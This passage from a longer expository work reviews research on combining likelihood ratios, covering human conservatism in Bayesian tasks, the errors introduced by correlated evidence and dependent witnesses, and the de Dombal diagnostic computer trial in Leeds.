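The first editor's bias of 20 percent is too small to notice in a single answer, but over ten pairs with no bearing on the question, it would give him computed odds of 6.2 to 1 for beginnings. Over 60 items, the length of a war-warning scenario, it would multiply the odds by about 56,000. Suppose ten of the findings from the engineer with the dam analysis are irrelevant, and she rates each as 20 percent more probable if the analysis is wrong. Her odds of a fatal error would start at 1 to 4 and end at about 1.5 to 1, raising the probability from 20 percent to 61 percent.

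Other kinds of error do less damage. If each ratio is off by a factor of 1.2 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and after ten items the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. If a person consistently reports the square root of each ratio, the product is the square root of what it should be, so it is too small but still favors the correct hypothesis. A shared bias can move the product to the wrong side of even odds, which reverses the verdict.

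Phillips removed the bias by dividing each editor's computed odds after n pairs by bⁿ. The adjusted odds fell between the correct odds and the direct odds. He concluded that people misjudge single items and lose still more accuracy when they have to combine them.

He could make this correction only because he had the true ratios. He found each editor's bias by comparing the estimates with the counts they would have to replace in a real system. He also assumed the bias was the same for all 30 pairs, and he had to measure it separately in each round. If he had used the second editor's first-round bias to correct that editor's second-round estimates, the odds after ten pairs would have been wrong by a factor of about 200,000.

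To measure her bias, the engineer would need past analyses that she already knew to be sound or fatally flawed. She could count how often a cited figure was missing from its source in each group, and comparing the two rates would give her the true ratio for that check. But she could then use that ratio instead of her own estimate, so measuring her bias helps only with checks for which she has no counts, and only if her bias is about the same on those. An easier test would be to mix in some findings known to be irrelevant and see whether her ratios for them center on 1.

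The comparison also favored the computed odds because Phillips corrected them but not the direct odds. He could have used the same counts to measure how much each editor's direct odds understated the evidence, and then made them more extreme by that amount.

### Poker chips in bookbags

Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, describes how his group arrived at the poker-chip task on which he based much of the case for PIP. They began with a complicated task with four hypotheses and 12 possible observations, and displayed all 48 conditional probabilities. Nobody was nearly as certain as the data justified. The group then looked for the simplest task that would show the same effect.

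In the standard version, one bag holds 70 percent red chips and the other 30 percent, and each chip goes back after it is drawn. The correct odds depend only on how many more chips of one color than the other have been drawn. Each extra red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 70/30, so a lead of four red chips justifies odds of (70/30)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. According to Edwards's 1966 report, accuracy ratios in this task typically ran from 0.2 to 0.6. At 0.4, a person who should give odds of 30 to 1 gives about 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

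The size of the error depends heavily on the strength of the evidence. In one of Phillips and Edwards's experiments, 12 people had an average accuracy ratio of 0.32 with bags split 85 to 15, and 0.52 with bags split 70 to 30. With bags split 55 to 45, where each chip is very weak evidence, the ratio was 1.42, so they revised their opinions too much. Edwards found the same overreaction in a more complicated task when the information was nearly worthless. In PIP, people judge many weak items one at a time, and if they exaggerate those items too, the product will be too extreme.

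The six newspaper editors had first practiced with poker chips, where their accuracy ratios averaged between 0.72 and 0.99, although one bold editor pulled the averages up. With letter pairs, their ratios were only 0.29 and 0.08. Phillips suggested that the ratios fell because there were 30 possible observations instead of two, and because the editors had to guess how often each one occurred, whereas the experimenter had told them the contents of the chip bags.

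### Three explanations of conservatism

Whether a machine should do the combining depends on why people revise too little. Edwards favored an explanation that psychologists call misaggregation, in which people judge each item well enough but combine the judgments badly because they fail to multiply. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, lists eight studies in which applying Bayes's theorem to people's own likelihood ratios gave better results than letting people combine the evidence themselves. The studies range from abstract laboratory tasks to military simulations and medical diagnosis. If this explanation is right, the case for machine combination is as strong as it can be, because the machine takes over the step that people get wrong.

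The psychologist Lee Beach defended a different account, misperception. Suppose someone looking at the 70–30 bags reacts as if the split were 60–40. A lead of four red chips then gives (60/40)⁴, or about 5 to 1, where 30 to 1 is correct. The person multiplies correctly, but each ratio is too small. A computer given the same ratios would also arrive at 5 to 1, so PIP would gain nothing. Teaching people how the evidence arises would help, and in one study that Du Charme cites, people's revisions improved as their sense of how often each sample occurs became more accurate.

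Edwards objected to most of the evidence for misperception. The experimenters had usually asked people how probable a whole sample, such as three chips, was under each hypothesis, and then checked whether their final opinions agreed with these answers. But judging three chips together already involves combining them, so the agreement might show only that people combine equally badly in both tasks. Phillips avoided this problem by asking about one letter pair at a time, and he found evidence of both misperception and poor combining.

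Du Charme thought that neither account explained why people err on the side of caution, since someone who combines evidence badly could just as well overshoot. Nor did either explain why people's first revision in a sequence is usually close to correct, or why they become more conservative as the evidence gets stronger. He proposed that people process the evidence properly but have a response bias, a reluctance to state extreme odds.

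To test this, he showed 26 students the heights of people drawn at random from either American men or American women, and asked for the odds between the two groups. The median answer was close to correct when the correct odds were within about 10 to 1 in either direction. Beyond that, the answers fell far short of the correct odds, and the number of heights made little difference. For a single height with correct odds of about 950 to 1, the median answer was 12 to 1. For two heights with correct combined odds of about 860 to 1, it was 10 to 1. Judging a single height requires no combining of heights, so bad combining was not the whole problem.

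Du Charme also showed students the same height sometimes when the odds were already extreme and sometimes when they were not. Students gave it a ratio about 1.47 times as large when the odds were not extreme. This difference also compounds. Once the odds pass 10 to 1, the running odds a person states become lower than those a machine would compute from someone's separate ratios, by a factor of about 2 after two more items in the same direction, 5 after four and 10 after six.

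When Du Charme started the students at odds of 100 to 1, they revised them to nearly 1,000 to 1, so fear of large numbers is not quite the explanation. They seemed reluctant to move more than about tenfold from the odds the experimenter had given them. Du Charme leaned toward a bias in how people use odds, but admitted that the cause could also be a limit on how much evidence they can take in. A second experiment, with the lengths of fish from invented species, gave much the same results, so familiarity with human heights was not responsible.

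Other experiments show that the form of the answer affects conservatism but does not fully explain it. Edwards's group compared people who stated probabilities with people who stated odds, on the theory that a scale ending at 0 and 1 leaves too little room near its ends. Those who stated odds were less conservative, but still clearly so. In another of the group's experiments, seven students judged the same kind of chip samples in two ways. For leads of up to six chips, their accuracy ratios were between 0.63 and 0.72 when they bid for a bet on one of the bags, and between 0.39 and 0.62 when they picked a bet from a table.

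Du Charme concluded that his results weakened the original reason for PIP, since people can combine evidence accurately within a limited range. He still thought PIP useful, because a person who judges one modest item at a time never has to state a large number. But a very strong item still requires one. If the engineer makes a discovery worth 950 to 1 and enters it as 12 to 1, the final odds will be too low by a factor of about 80, whether she or a machine does the multiplying. Du Charme did not worry much about this, because he believed such strong evidence rarely or never turns up in real diagnostic work, but someone checking an AI system's output can't assume it will be that rare.

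Wheeler and Edwards tested all three explanations on the kind of material Du Charme had used, and concluded that misaggregation was the correct one (*Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*). Other researchers did not consider the question settled.

### Is caution a mistake?

All three explanations assume that people who revise less than Bayes's theorem prescribes are making an error. Robert Winkler, a decision theorist, and Allan Murphy, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, questioned this in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*. They argue that people may bring habits into the laboratory that work well outside it. Draws from a bag are conditionally independent, the contents of the bag stay the same, and the experimenter reports every color correctly. In ordinary life, a second report often repeats part of the first,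 conditions change as evidence comes in, sources make mistakes, and most evidence is weak. A person who discounts each new item for these reasons will look conservative in an experiment with poker chips.

Winkler and Murphy's best support is that conservatism often shrank or disappeared when experimenters made the task more realistic. In an earlier study with heights, Du Charme and Cameron Peterson found only about half as much conservatism as in experiments with two colors of chips. Winkler and Murphy also cite David Schum and his colleagues, who thought it curious that people did better on complicated problems than on the simplest one imaginable. Chinnis and Peterson tested one version of the argument, that people are cautious because they expect conditions to change, and their results appeared to refute it. Winkler and Murphy replied that this experiment was artificial too.

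The letter-pair results count against them. The editors knew their own prose far better than any bag of chips, yet they were more conservative when judging it. Still, drawing letter pairs at random from an imaginary bag is not an everyday task, so familiar material may not have been enough to make the situation natural.

Edwards had considered the possibility of artifacts from the start, and his 1965 report describes several checks. The observations in the first experiment had not looked like typical data under any of the hypotheses, so his group tried data that did, but this made no difference. Presenting the items one at a time or all together made little difference. In another study, people worked from their own estimates of the conditional probabilities, so that the numbers matched their intuitions, but they were still conservative. Harold Dale gave 64 people 60 items of evidence each,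 presenting the problem in either a military or an abstract setting, and found conservatism again.

These checks rule out some kinds of confusion about the task, but they don't test whether people discount evidence out of habit. Winkler and Murphy quote Edwards, who wrote that people may really be inefficient and get away with it because everyday life demands little, or they may not be so inefficient outside the laboratory.

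Of the four explanations, this is the most damaging to machine combination. If people's caution is a reasonable allowance for overlapping and unreliable reports, a formula that multiplies their ratios removes the allowance but not the overlap. But a general habit of caution is crude. It would help the engineer if ten of her findings all relied on one bad rainfall record, but mislead her if they came from ten separate parts of the analysis. A formula could do better than either habit or plain multiplication if someone specified which findings overlap.

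Edwards later stressed overconfidence, the opposite danger from conservatism. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, describes a chain of analysts. A photo interpreter thinks that a blob is a tank. The next analyst reports that the enemy is moving tanks along a certain road, and the one above him reports that an attack is imminent. Edwards expected such systems to neglect serious violations of conditional independence and typically to produce overconfident conclusions at the top.

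## What happens when the pieces of evidence are correlated

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives every item of evidence its full weight, even one that only repeats an earlier item. Edwards addressed this problem briefly in his 1966 report by distinguishing two reasons why evidence may be correlated. In one example, Russia cancels all army furloughs and recalls its diplomats from the United States. These events tend to happen together because a coming war would cause both. But once we know whether war is coming, the recall does not make the canceled furloughs any more probable. The two items are conditionally independent, so multiplying their ratios is correct.

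Multiplying gives wrong results when the items are correlated for some reason other than the truth of a hypothesis. *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978) gives the example of two aircraft that photograph the same place an hour apart. Both photographs show a large fuzzy object that might be a camouflaged missile site. The second photograph adds little evidence, because the object will probably still be there an hour later whether or not it is a missile site.

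Edwards had hoped that designers could often ignore such links, especially in data from technical sensors, but the photographs come from a technical sensor. Even his harmless example is doubtful, because a crisis that stops short of war could also lead Russia to cancel furloughs and recall diplomats. Suppose such a crisis has a 5 percent chance of happening if no war is coming. Each event has a 60 percent chance of happening in a crisis, a 1 percent chance in calm times and a 90 percent chance before a war, and within each of these situations the two events are independent. Each event is then about 23 times as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 520 to 1, but the correct ratio for the pair is about 45 to 1. Multiplying overstates the evidence because, if no war is coming, the first event probably means there is a crisis, which makes the second event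 more likely too.

The same thing can happen with any hypothesis that covers several situations. "The dam analysis contains no fatal error" covers both careful analyses and sloppy ones that happen to reach a sound conclusion. A sloppy analysis produces many small mistakes. If the engineer finds ten of them and multiplies ten ratios, she counts the sloppiness ten times.

### The correct rule

The definition of conditional probability gives the correct ratio for two items. If A is true, the probability of seeing both D₁ and D₂ is P(D₁|A) × P(D₂|A, D₁). The second term is the probability of D₂ for someone who knows that A is true and has already seen D₁. Writing the same line for B and dividing gives

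P(D₁, D₂|A) / P(D₁, D₂|B) = [P(D₁|A) / P(D₁|B)] × [P(D₂|A, D₁) / P(D₂|B, D₁)]

A third item adds a factor conditional on both D₁ and D₂, and so on. This is the chain rule, and it holds whether or not the items are independent. Simple multiplication replaces the factor for D₂ with P(D₂|A) / P(D₂|B), which leaves out any effect of D₁ on the weight of D₂.

Suppose five reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3 when judged alone. Multiplying these ratios gives 3⁵, or 243 to 1. But if the last four reports copy the first, they were certain to agree with it under either hypothesis, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the first report. The correct combined ratio is therefore 3 to 1. Starting from even odds, that is a probability of 75 percent, whereas multiplying the standalone ratios gives 99.6 percent.

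Partial copying weakens the evidence nearly as much. Suppose an independent report favors A with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true, a ratio of 3. Each of the last four reporters has a 50 percent chance of copying the first report and otherwise investigates independently. If the first report favors A, a later reporter agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if A is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if B is true. Each later report that agrees therefore has a ratio of only about 1.33, and five reports for A together favor it by about 9.5 to 1.

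This calculation needs the probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, not just their ratio. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, whose ratio is also 3, a later report would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.18. So when reports are dependent, combining them may again require the probabilities that the war-warning experimenters had found too hard to judge.

Dependence can also make two items stronger together than apart. In Edwards's example, detectives suspect a left-handed man of a murder in which the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Suppose that 10 percent of people are left-handed, and that a left-handed killer strikes from the left 80 percent of the time and a right-handed one 10 percent of the time. The suspect's left-handedness alone has a ratio of 1, because left-handedness is no more common among murderers than among other people. The direction of the blow alone also has a ratio of 1, because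 without knowing which hand the suspect uses, a blow from the left is equally probable whether or not he did it. But if he is guilty, the chance of both facts is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If someone else is guilty, it is 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017, where 0.17 is the overall chance of a blow from the left. The ratio for the pair is therefore 4.7, but someone who judged the facts separately would dismiss both.

The engineer could make the same mistake. One page of the dam analysis lists flows in cubic feet per second, and a formula forty pages later takes flows in cubic meters per second. Each page is fine on its own, so only someone who compares the two will discover that the calculation is off by a factor of 35.

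### Two honest witnesses to the same fact

Reports can be dependent even if nobody copies anybody else. David Schum, who had worked on the Ohio State threat experiments, later studied courtroom evidence with Anne Martin. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), they derive likelihood ratios for testimony that bears on guilt only through an intermediate fact, such as whether the defendant was at the scene.

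Suppose the defendant was at the scene with probability 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent. A witness reports seeing him with probability 0.8 if he was there and 0.1 if he was not. One such report is 4.3 times as probable if he is guilty. Two reports from witnesses who never met are together 7.9 times as probable if he is guilty. The first report has already made his presence fairly probable, so the second adds a factor of only 1.8. Multiplying 4.3 by 4.3 would give a ratio of 18, which is too high because even certain knowledge that he was at the scene would give a ratio of only 9.

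If a faulty rainfall record is five times as probable in a fatally flawed dam analysis as in a sound one, then findings that point only to a faulty record can together multiply the odds of a fatal flaw by at most five, no matter how many there are.

If the reported event is rare, multiplying the witnesses' individual ratios can undervalue the second witness. For example, the same two witnesses might report an event that has probability 0.1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.001 if he is innocent. One report has a ratio of only 1.7, because it is probably a mistake. Two reports together have a ratio of 6.9, but multiplication gives 2.9. The second witness helps mainly by making it less likely that the first was mistaken. Schum and Martin point out that the event's rarity matters in this way, and that ignoring redundancy does not always overvalue the later testimony.

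### How many judgments a set of judgments is worth

The errors people make when judging evidence can also be correlated, even if the evidence is not. Two reviewers may have learned the same wrong rule, or one tired reviewer may have made both judgments. Suppose n judgments have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. If s² is the variance of one judgment's error, the variance of the average is

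(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent judgments would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 5 judgments | 10 judgments | 60 judgments | No limit on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 60 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 15.2 | 20 |
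| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is 1/r. With a correlation of 0.2, sixty judgments are worth fewer than five independent ones, and collecting more hardly helps. The formula also applies to overlapping rubric criteria and to AI graders that share errors.

The correlation that matters is between errors, not between judgments. Two accurate reviewers will agree on most answers because both are right. That agreement is harmless, like the correlation in Edwards's example between two effects of a coming war. Measuring r therefore requires cases with known answers.

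An experiment by Norman Dalkey, described by Fischer and colleagues, shows the effect of shared error. Dalkey asked 29 people to estimate quantities such as the US gross national product. Averaging five people's answers reduced the error by 42 percent, and averaging all 29 reduced it by 65 percent. If error falls with the square root of the number of independent judgments, the five people were equivalent to about three independent judges, and the 29 to about eight. These results imply correlations (r) of 0.17 and 0.09, so no single value of r fits both exactly.

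Correlated errors matter even more in a product, as the newspaper editors' shared bias toward beginnings showed. The errors don't have to be perfectly correlated to do harm. If ten likelihood ratios are each typically off by a factor of 1.2 and the errors in their logs have a correlation of 0.5, the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.9, roughly twice the factor for independent errors.

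### Do people notice the overlap?

If people who see all the evidence notice which items overlap, their overall verdicts could be better than the computer's. Several experiments tested this using data for which the experimenters could calculate the correct odds.

In a 1966 experiment by Schum, people drew conclusions from six sources of data, and in some conditions two pairs of sources were dependent. Schum told them which sources to watch for dependence and had them tally how often the linked data occurred together. Fischer and colleagues report that people adjusted for the dependence fairly well. On average, their answers were much closer to a Bayesian calculation that included the dependence than to one that ignored it. Individuals did less well, and their rank correlations with the first calculation were typically between 0.5 and 0.65.

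Schum, Southard and Wombolt then varied the amount of evidence in three experiments. With six items, some of them linked in pairs, people's own conclusions were close to correct. With 12 or 18 items, they were much too cautious. As in Schum's earlier experiment, the participants had a lot of practice with such tasks and knew where to look for the links. The experiments therefore show that people can use a link they know about when there is little evidence, but they don't show that people can find links on their own.

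The clearest case of PIP losing to people's own verdicts is a 1972 experiment by Domas and Peterson. When the data were conditionally independent, PIP did better, as it had in most earlier comparisons. But PIP's probabilities were too extreme when the data were redundant, and people's own verdicts were closer to correct. Those verdicts were also better than a modified PIP in which people estimated each ratio conditional on the earlier data, which in principle should have corrected for the redundancy. Fischer and colleagues report that Snapper and Peterson found something similar in real weather forecasting, where much of the data overlaps.

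People can win such a comparison without noticing any redundancy. The correct odds for the five copied reports are 3 to 1, and multiplication gives 243 to 1. A person who treats all five as independent, but is as conservative as people often were with poker chips (an accuracy ratio of 0.4), would say 9 to 1. That is much closer to the correct odds, but only because two mistakes partly cancel. Schum's 1966 experiment is better evidence that people can recognize dependence, because their answers followed the calculation that accounted for it.

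### People's general suspicion of dependent sources

In *Integrating dependent evidence*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018) tested how people think dependence affects evidence. They asked 200 Americans to imagine a plane crash that had a 50 percent chance of being caused by sabotage. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate it, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time when working alone. In one scenario Bailey sees Campbell's report before finishing her own, and in the other she does not. The participants said which scenario more strongly supported sabotage before any report, after Bailey reported sabotage, and after Campbell either agreed or disagreed with her.

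A dependent report does not always count for less. Suppose Bailey's error rate falls to 10 percent if Campbell's report is correct and rises to 40 percent if it is wrong. The probabilities of sabotage are then as follows.

| What the experts have reported | Bailey saw Campbell's report | Bailey did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage, nothing yet from Campbell | 84% | 80% |
| Both report sabotage | 90% | 94% |
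| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 60% | 50% |

Dependence reduces the support from Bailey's report only when she and Campbell agree. If only her report is known, it reflects some of Campbell's information as well as her own. If they disagree, she has seen his conclusion and rejected it, which she does more often when he is wrong.

Participants estimated Bailey's error rate, with a median of 15 percent if Campbell's report was correct and 36 percent if Campbell's report was wrong. Pilditch and colleagues used each person's estimates to calculate which scenario that person should have chosen. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. When both experts reported sabotage, 46 percent of participants chose correctly. The share was 34 percent after Bailey's report alone and 36 percent after contradictory reports, no better than guessing. People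 tended to favor the independent scenario even when, by their own estimates, they should have chosen the dependent one.

So holistic judges may notice that pieces of evidence are linked and still adjust in the wrong direction. An overseer might dismiss a second reviewer's disagreement because that reviewer had read the first review, although the disagreement deserves extra attention. Simple multiplication does no better here, because it would cancel the two contradictory reports and leave the probability at 50 percent.

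### Testimony judged whole and in parts

Schum and Martin had 20 students at Rice University judge 12 invented criminal cases over five and a half weeks. Each case contained four to six main pieces of testimony, along with evidence about matters such as the witnesses' credibility. The students judged every case in three ways:

- For the whole case, they gave one likelihood ratio for guilt against innocence.
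- For each witness, they gave a separate ratio, and the computer multiplied the ratios. When a witness's testimony overlapped with earlier testimony, the instructions told students to take the earlier testimony into account.
- For each link in the reasoning, they gave conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a witness would report seeing the defendant if he was not there. The computer combined these by the chain rule.

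Students double counted evidence when they judged one witness at a time. Schum and Martin compared the weight students gave to the first and second of two similarly credible witnesses who said the same thing. A slope of 1 means the second witness generally got as much weight as the first, and the slopes for four such pairs ranged from 0.84 to 1.16. When the students judged the individual links instead, the slopes for the same pairs fell to 0.17–0.66. For witnesses who reported different but overlapping facts, the slopes fell from 0.78–1.11 to 0.19–0.27.

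Students also had trouble with contradictions. When they judged witness by witness and the second witness contradicted the first, they gave the second's testimony no weight or counted it for the same side as the first's in 57 of 120 judgments. But their answers about the individual links put that testimony on the opposite side.

Schum and Martin present double counting as a fault of holistic judgment, by which they mean judging one witness's testimony as a whole. A single ratio for an entire case does not show how much weight the student gave to the second witness, so the experiment cannot establish whether people double-count when they give a plain verdict. They do double-count when asked for a conditional ratio, which may help explain why Domas and Peterson's modified PIP failed.

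The invented cases had no correct answers, so Schum and Martin could test only whether the methods agreed. The whole-case ratio favored the same side as the product of the witness ratios in 55 percent of judgments, and the same side as the most detailed calculation in 65 percent. The two calculations agreed with each other in 76 percent, but this does not show that they are right, since both multiply across witnesses. Still, the methods disagreed so frequently that the choice of method would often decide which side the evidence appears to favor.

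### When wrong odds still pick the right answer

Dependence always matters for accurate probabilities, but it matters less if the only task is to pick the most probable hypothesis. The copied reports favor A whether the computed odds are 3 to 1 or 243 to 1.

Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1972 with profiles from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, used to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. She compared a Bayesian formula that included the dependencies between the questionnaire's scales with one that left them out. Both gave the correct diagnosis a probability above one half equally often. Fischer and colleagues object that this measure is insensitive because it treats 51 percent and 99 percent as the same. The study also compared only formulas, so it does not show how well a clinician would have handled the overlap.

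Computer scientists have since seen similar results many times with naive Bayes, a method that ignores all dependence between features. *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?* (Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares, 2017) describes the method's robust performance on a wide range of problems as somewhat puzzling, given how strong the assumption of independence is.

A simulation in *A Study of Bayesian Inference in Medical Diagnosis* (Herzig, 1976) shows how diagnosis can fail when it treats dependent symptoms as independent. Herzig invented populations with six equally common diseases and six symptoms. In each disease, the presence of one symptom changed the probability of another. A computer generated 500 patients with each disease and used them to estimate how common each symptom was. It then diagnosed all 64 combinations of symptoms as if the symptoms were independent,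 and Herzig counted how often the result matched the diagnosis from the true probabilities. He measured dependence by how much the presence of the first symptom changed the probability of the second, averaged over the diseases.

| Population | Matches with independent symptoms | Matches with an average change of 0.13 to 0.14 | Matches with the largest average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.0 | 27.4 and 30.6 (two settings) | 20.0 (change of 0.64) |
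| Second | 58.2 | 53.0 | 36.2 (change of 0.48) |
| Third | 59.2 | 48.6 | 20.4 (change of 0.73) |

The matches fall short of 64 even with independent symptoms because the computer had to estimate the probabilities from a sample. More patients reduce that estimation error but don't correct for dependence between symptoms. In an earlier trial, raising the number of patients per disease from 50 to 1,000 increased the matches from 36.0 to 59.8 when the symptoms were independent, but only from 17.8 to 19.4 when the dependence was strongest.

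To make the diagnoses difficult, Herzig chose probabilities so that usually no disease reached 50 percent. When several diseases are about equally likely, a modest error can change which one ranks first, whereas Lichtenstein's formulas had only two diagnoses to choose between. The linked symptoms also differed from disease to disease, so ignoring the links distorted some diseases' scores more than others. Herzig counted every combination of symptoms equally, however rare, so 20 matches out of 64 does not mean that 31 percent of patients would get the best diagnosis. Like Lichtenstein, he compared only formulas.

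An engineer who only needs to know which of two dam analyses is worse may get the right answer from a formula that ignores dependence. But if she will approve an analysis only when the odds in its favor exceed 100 to 1, her approval depends on whether those odds are 3 to 1 or 243 to 1.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to judge correlated items together. In a system that Schum, Southard and Wombolt called semi-PIP, people sort the data into bundles so that items in different bundles are conditionally independent. They give one likelihood ratio for each bundle, and the computer multiplies the ratios. Semi-PIP was no more accurate than people's own verdicts with six items, but it was substantially more accurate with larger sets.

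This makes each bundle a small holistic judgment. If nearly everything is linked, the bundle becomes the whole case and the formula has nothing left to combine. Someone also has to find the links, which the experimenters had done for the participants. Sixty items form 1,770 pairs, and the engineer's two hundred checks would form 19,900. Fischer and colleagues also warn that an intelligence report may be linked to one that arrived two months earlier. It would be more practical for the engineer to sort the findings by where they come from, putting everything that relies on the rainfall record into one bundle. But this would miss two findings linked because the same careless author wrote both passages.

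Asking for conditional ratios keeps the judgments separate and matches the chain rule exactly. But the reviewer has to remember every earlier item that bears on the current one and work out how much weight the current one still adds. She is then doing part of the combining herself, and the experiments suggest that people do it badly. Schum and Martin's students double-counted despite instructions to allow for the earlier testimony, and Domas and Peterson's participants did better with an overall verdict.

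Averaging avoids having to work out which pieces of evidence are correlated. If five reports each imply 75 percent, their average is 75 percent, which is correct if they are copies but far too low if they are independent. Budescu and Yu (2006), in *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, studied people who received forecasts from two or three advisors with overlapping information. Overall, people's conclusions were closest to an average of the forecasts, but were nearer to the result of multiplying when the advisors gave extreme forecasts that agreed. In surveys, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) also found a tendency to average. These studies describe what people do and do not show that averaging is more accurate.

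Separate evidence supports averaging several people's probabilities. Fischer and colleagues describe a study of football forecasts by Robert Winkler in which the average forecast beat 95 percent of the individuals, and a stock market study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein in which the experts' average beat all 72 participants. Both studies compared the average only with individual forecasts, though, not with a formula that multiplied them.

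In a simple case, multiplying and averaging are the two extremes of one formula. Suppose each item is a measurement with normally distributed error of the same size, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The correct log likelihood ratio for all n items is then the average of their separate log ratios multiplied by the effective number of items, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). This is ordinary multiplication when r is 0 and the average of the log ratios when r is 1. If five such items each have a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is about 21 to 1 at a correlation of 0.2 and about 6 to 1 at 0.5. The adjustment is easy to compute, but someone has to estimate r from past cases. A single r also can't represent a mixture of copied and independent reports, or facts like those in the murder case that matter only together.

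The most thorough remedy is to state what connects the items and have the computer apply the chain rule. Fischer and colleagues describe two experiments by Charles Gettys and others that did this. In one, people inferred a student's major from height and a test score, which were informative only because they indicated the student's sex. People's own conclusions were good but slightly cautious, and the computed odds were almost exactly correct, so the gain was small. In the other, the fact linking the evidence to the conclusion had more than two possible values, and people's own conclusions were much too extreme, while the computed odds stayed close to correct.

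Accounting for correlation requires many more questions. Schum and Martin's students each gave 332 probabilities for 60 pieces of testimony, or between five and six per piece. This was possible only because Schum and Martin had drawn the links in advance. Without any simplifying assumptions, ten yes-or-no findings would require 1,023 probabilities under each hypothesis, compared with ten if the findings were independent.

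A partial model can be much smaller. If the engineer suspects that ten findings all reflect one bad rainfall record, she can estimate how much more probable a bad record is in a fatally flawed analysis than in a sound one, and then how strongly each finding indicates a bad record. The computer can combine these estimates without giving the ten findings together more weight than the bad record would deserve. She still has to notice that the findings share a cause, and she is more likely to do so if she has read the whole analysis.

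## Doctors and intelligence analysts on real cases

Most of the experiments so far used poker chips or invented wars and crimes. Doctors judge real cases, and an operation often shows within hours whether they were right. But before a formula can be used on real cases, someone has to do the preparation that the experimenters did for their participants: list the possible diseases, choose which symptoms to record, and count or estimate how common each symptom is in each disease. Any of these choices can make a formula do well or badly, regardless of how it combines the answers.

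### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues tested a diagnostic computer at the General Infirmary in Leeds, England. The patients were emergency cases whose abdominal pain had begun within the past week. A registrar, a doctor some years into surgical training, recorded each patient's symptoms. The team had already counted how common each symptom was in earlier patients with each of seven conditions. The computer combined these figures using Bayes's theorem, treating the symptoms as independent, and gave a probability for each condition. The doctors made their own diagnoses without seeing the result. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation or, if no cause appeared, from watching the patient recover.

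Herzig (1976) reports that the computer's first-ranked condition was right for 92 percent of 304 patients (25 errors), compared with 80 percent (62 errors) for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The registrars, whose findings the computer used, were right 77 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favored the senior doctors, because they often examined the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer.

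| Final diagnosis | Patients | Senior doctor right | Computer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain with no specific cause | 149 | 117 | 136 |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 75 | 84 |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Perforated ulcer | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Anything else | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 304 | 242 | 279 |

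The first two rows account for 28 of the computer's 37 extra correct diagnoses. Senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients whose pain had no specific cause, and the computer did so in 6. The senior doctors also missed more real cases of appendicitis than the computer did. Surgeons may reasonably lean toward diagnosing appendicitis, because missing it is more dangerous than operating unnecessarily, but that caution should have led them to miss fewer cases.

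The bottom row shows the drawback of a fixed list of hypotheses. The computer could not diagnose a bleeding ovarian cyst, for example, because that condition was not on the list. This mattered little in Leeds, since the seven listed conditions covered 97 percent of the patients and the doctors recognized only one of the other eight cases themselves. De Dombal's team had chosen acute abdominal pain partly because so few conditions cause it. An engineer checking a dam analysis has no such short list of possible errors.

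The computer had two advantages over the doctors in this trial. It weighed every symptom the same way each time, and it used records of how common the symptoms were, while the doctors had to rely on memory and training. Only the first advantage comes from having a machine combine the evidence. To separate the two, the team also ran the formula on probabilities that doctors had estimated.

Herzig reports that in 376 patients with acute abdominal pain, the formula was right 91 percent of the time when it used frequencies counted in 600 earlier patients, but 85 percent of the time when it used estimates from six clinicians. The patients and the formula were the same, so the whole loss came from the estimates. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a commentary on the Leeds work, reports that a study led by de Dombal's colleague Leaper also found a significant loss. The team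 had hoped that estimates might make large surveys of patients unnecessary, but concluded that they did not.

It is harder to tell whether the formula with estimated probabilities still did better than an unaided doctor. The computer with counted frequencies scored 91 percent on the 376 patients and 92 percent on the 304, so the two groups were probably about equally difficult. If so, the formula's 85 percent with estimates compares with about 80 percent for senior doctors, and the computer kept roughly half of its advantage after the switch to estimates. But a five-point gap between different groups of patients is weak evidence. The six clinicians together may also have known more than the one doctor at the bedside.

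### Cardiologists against their own numbers

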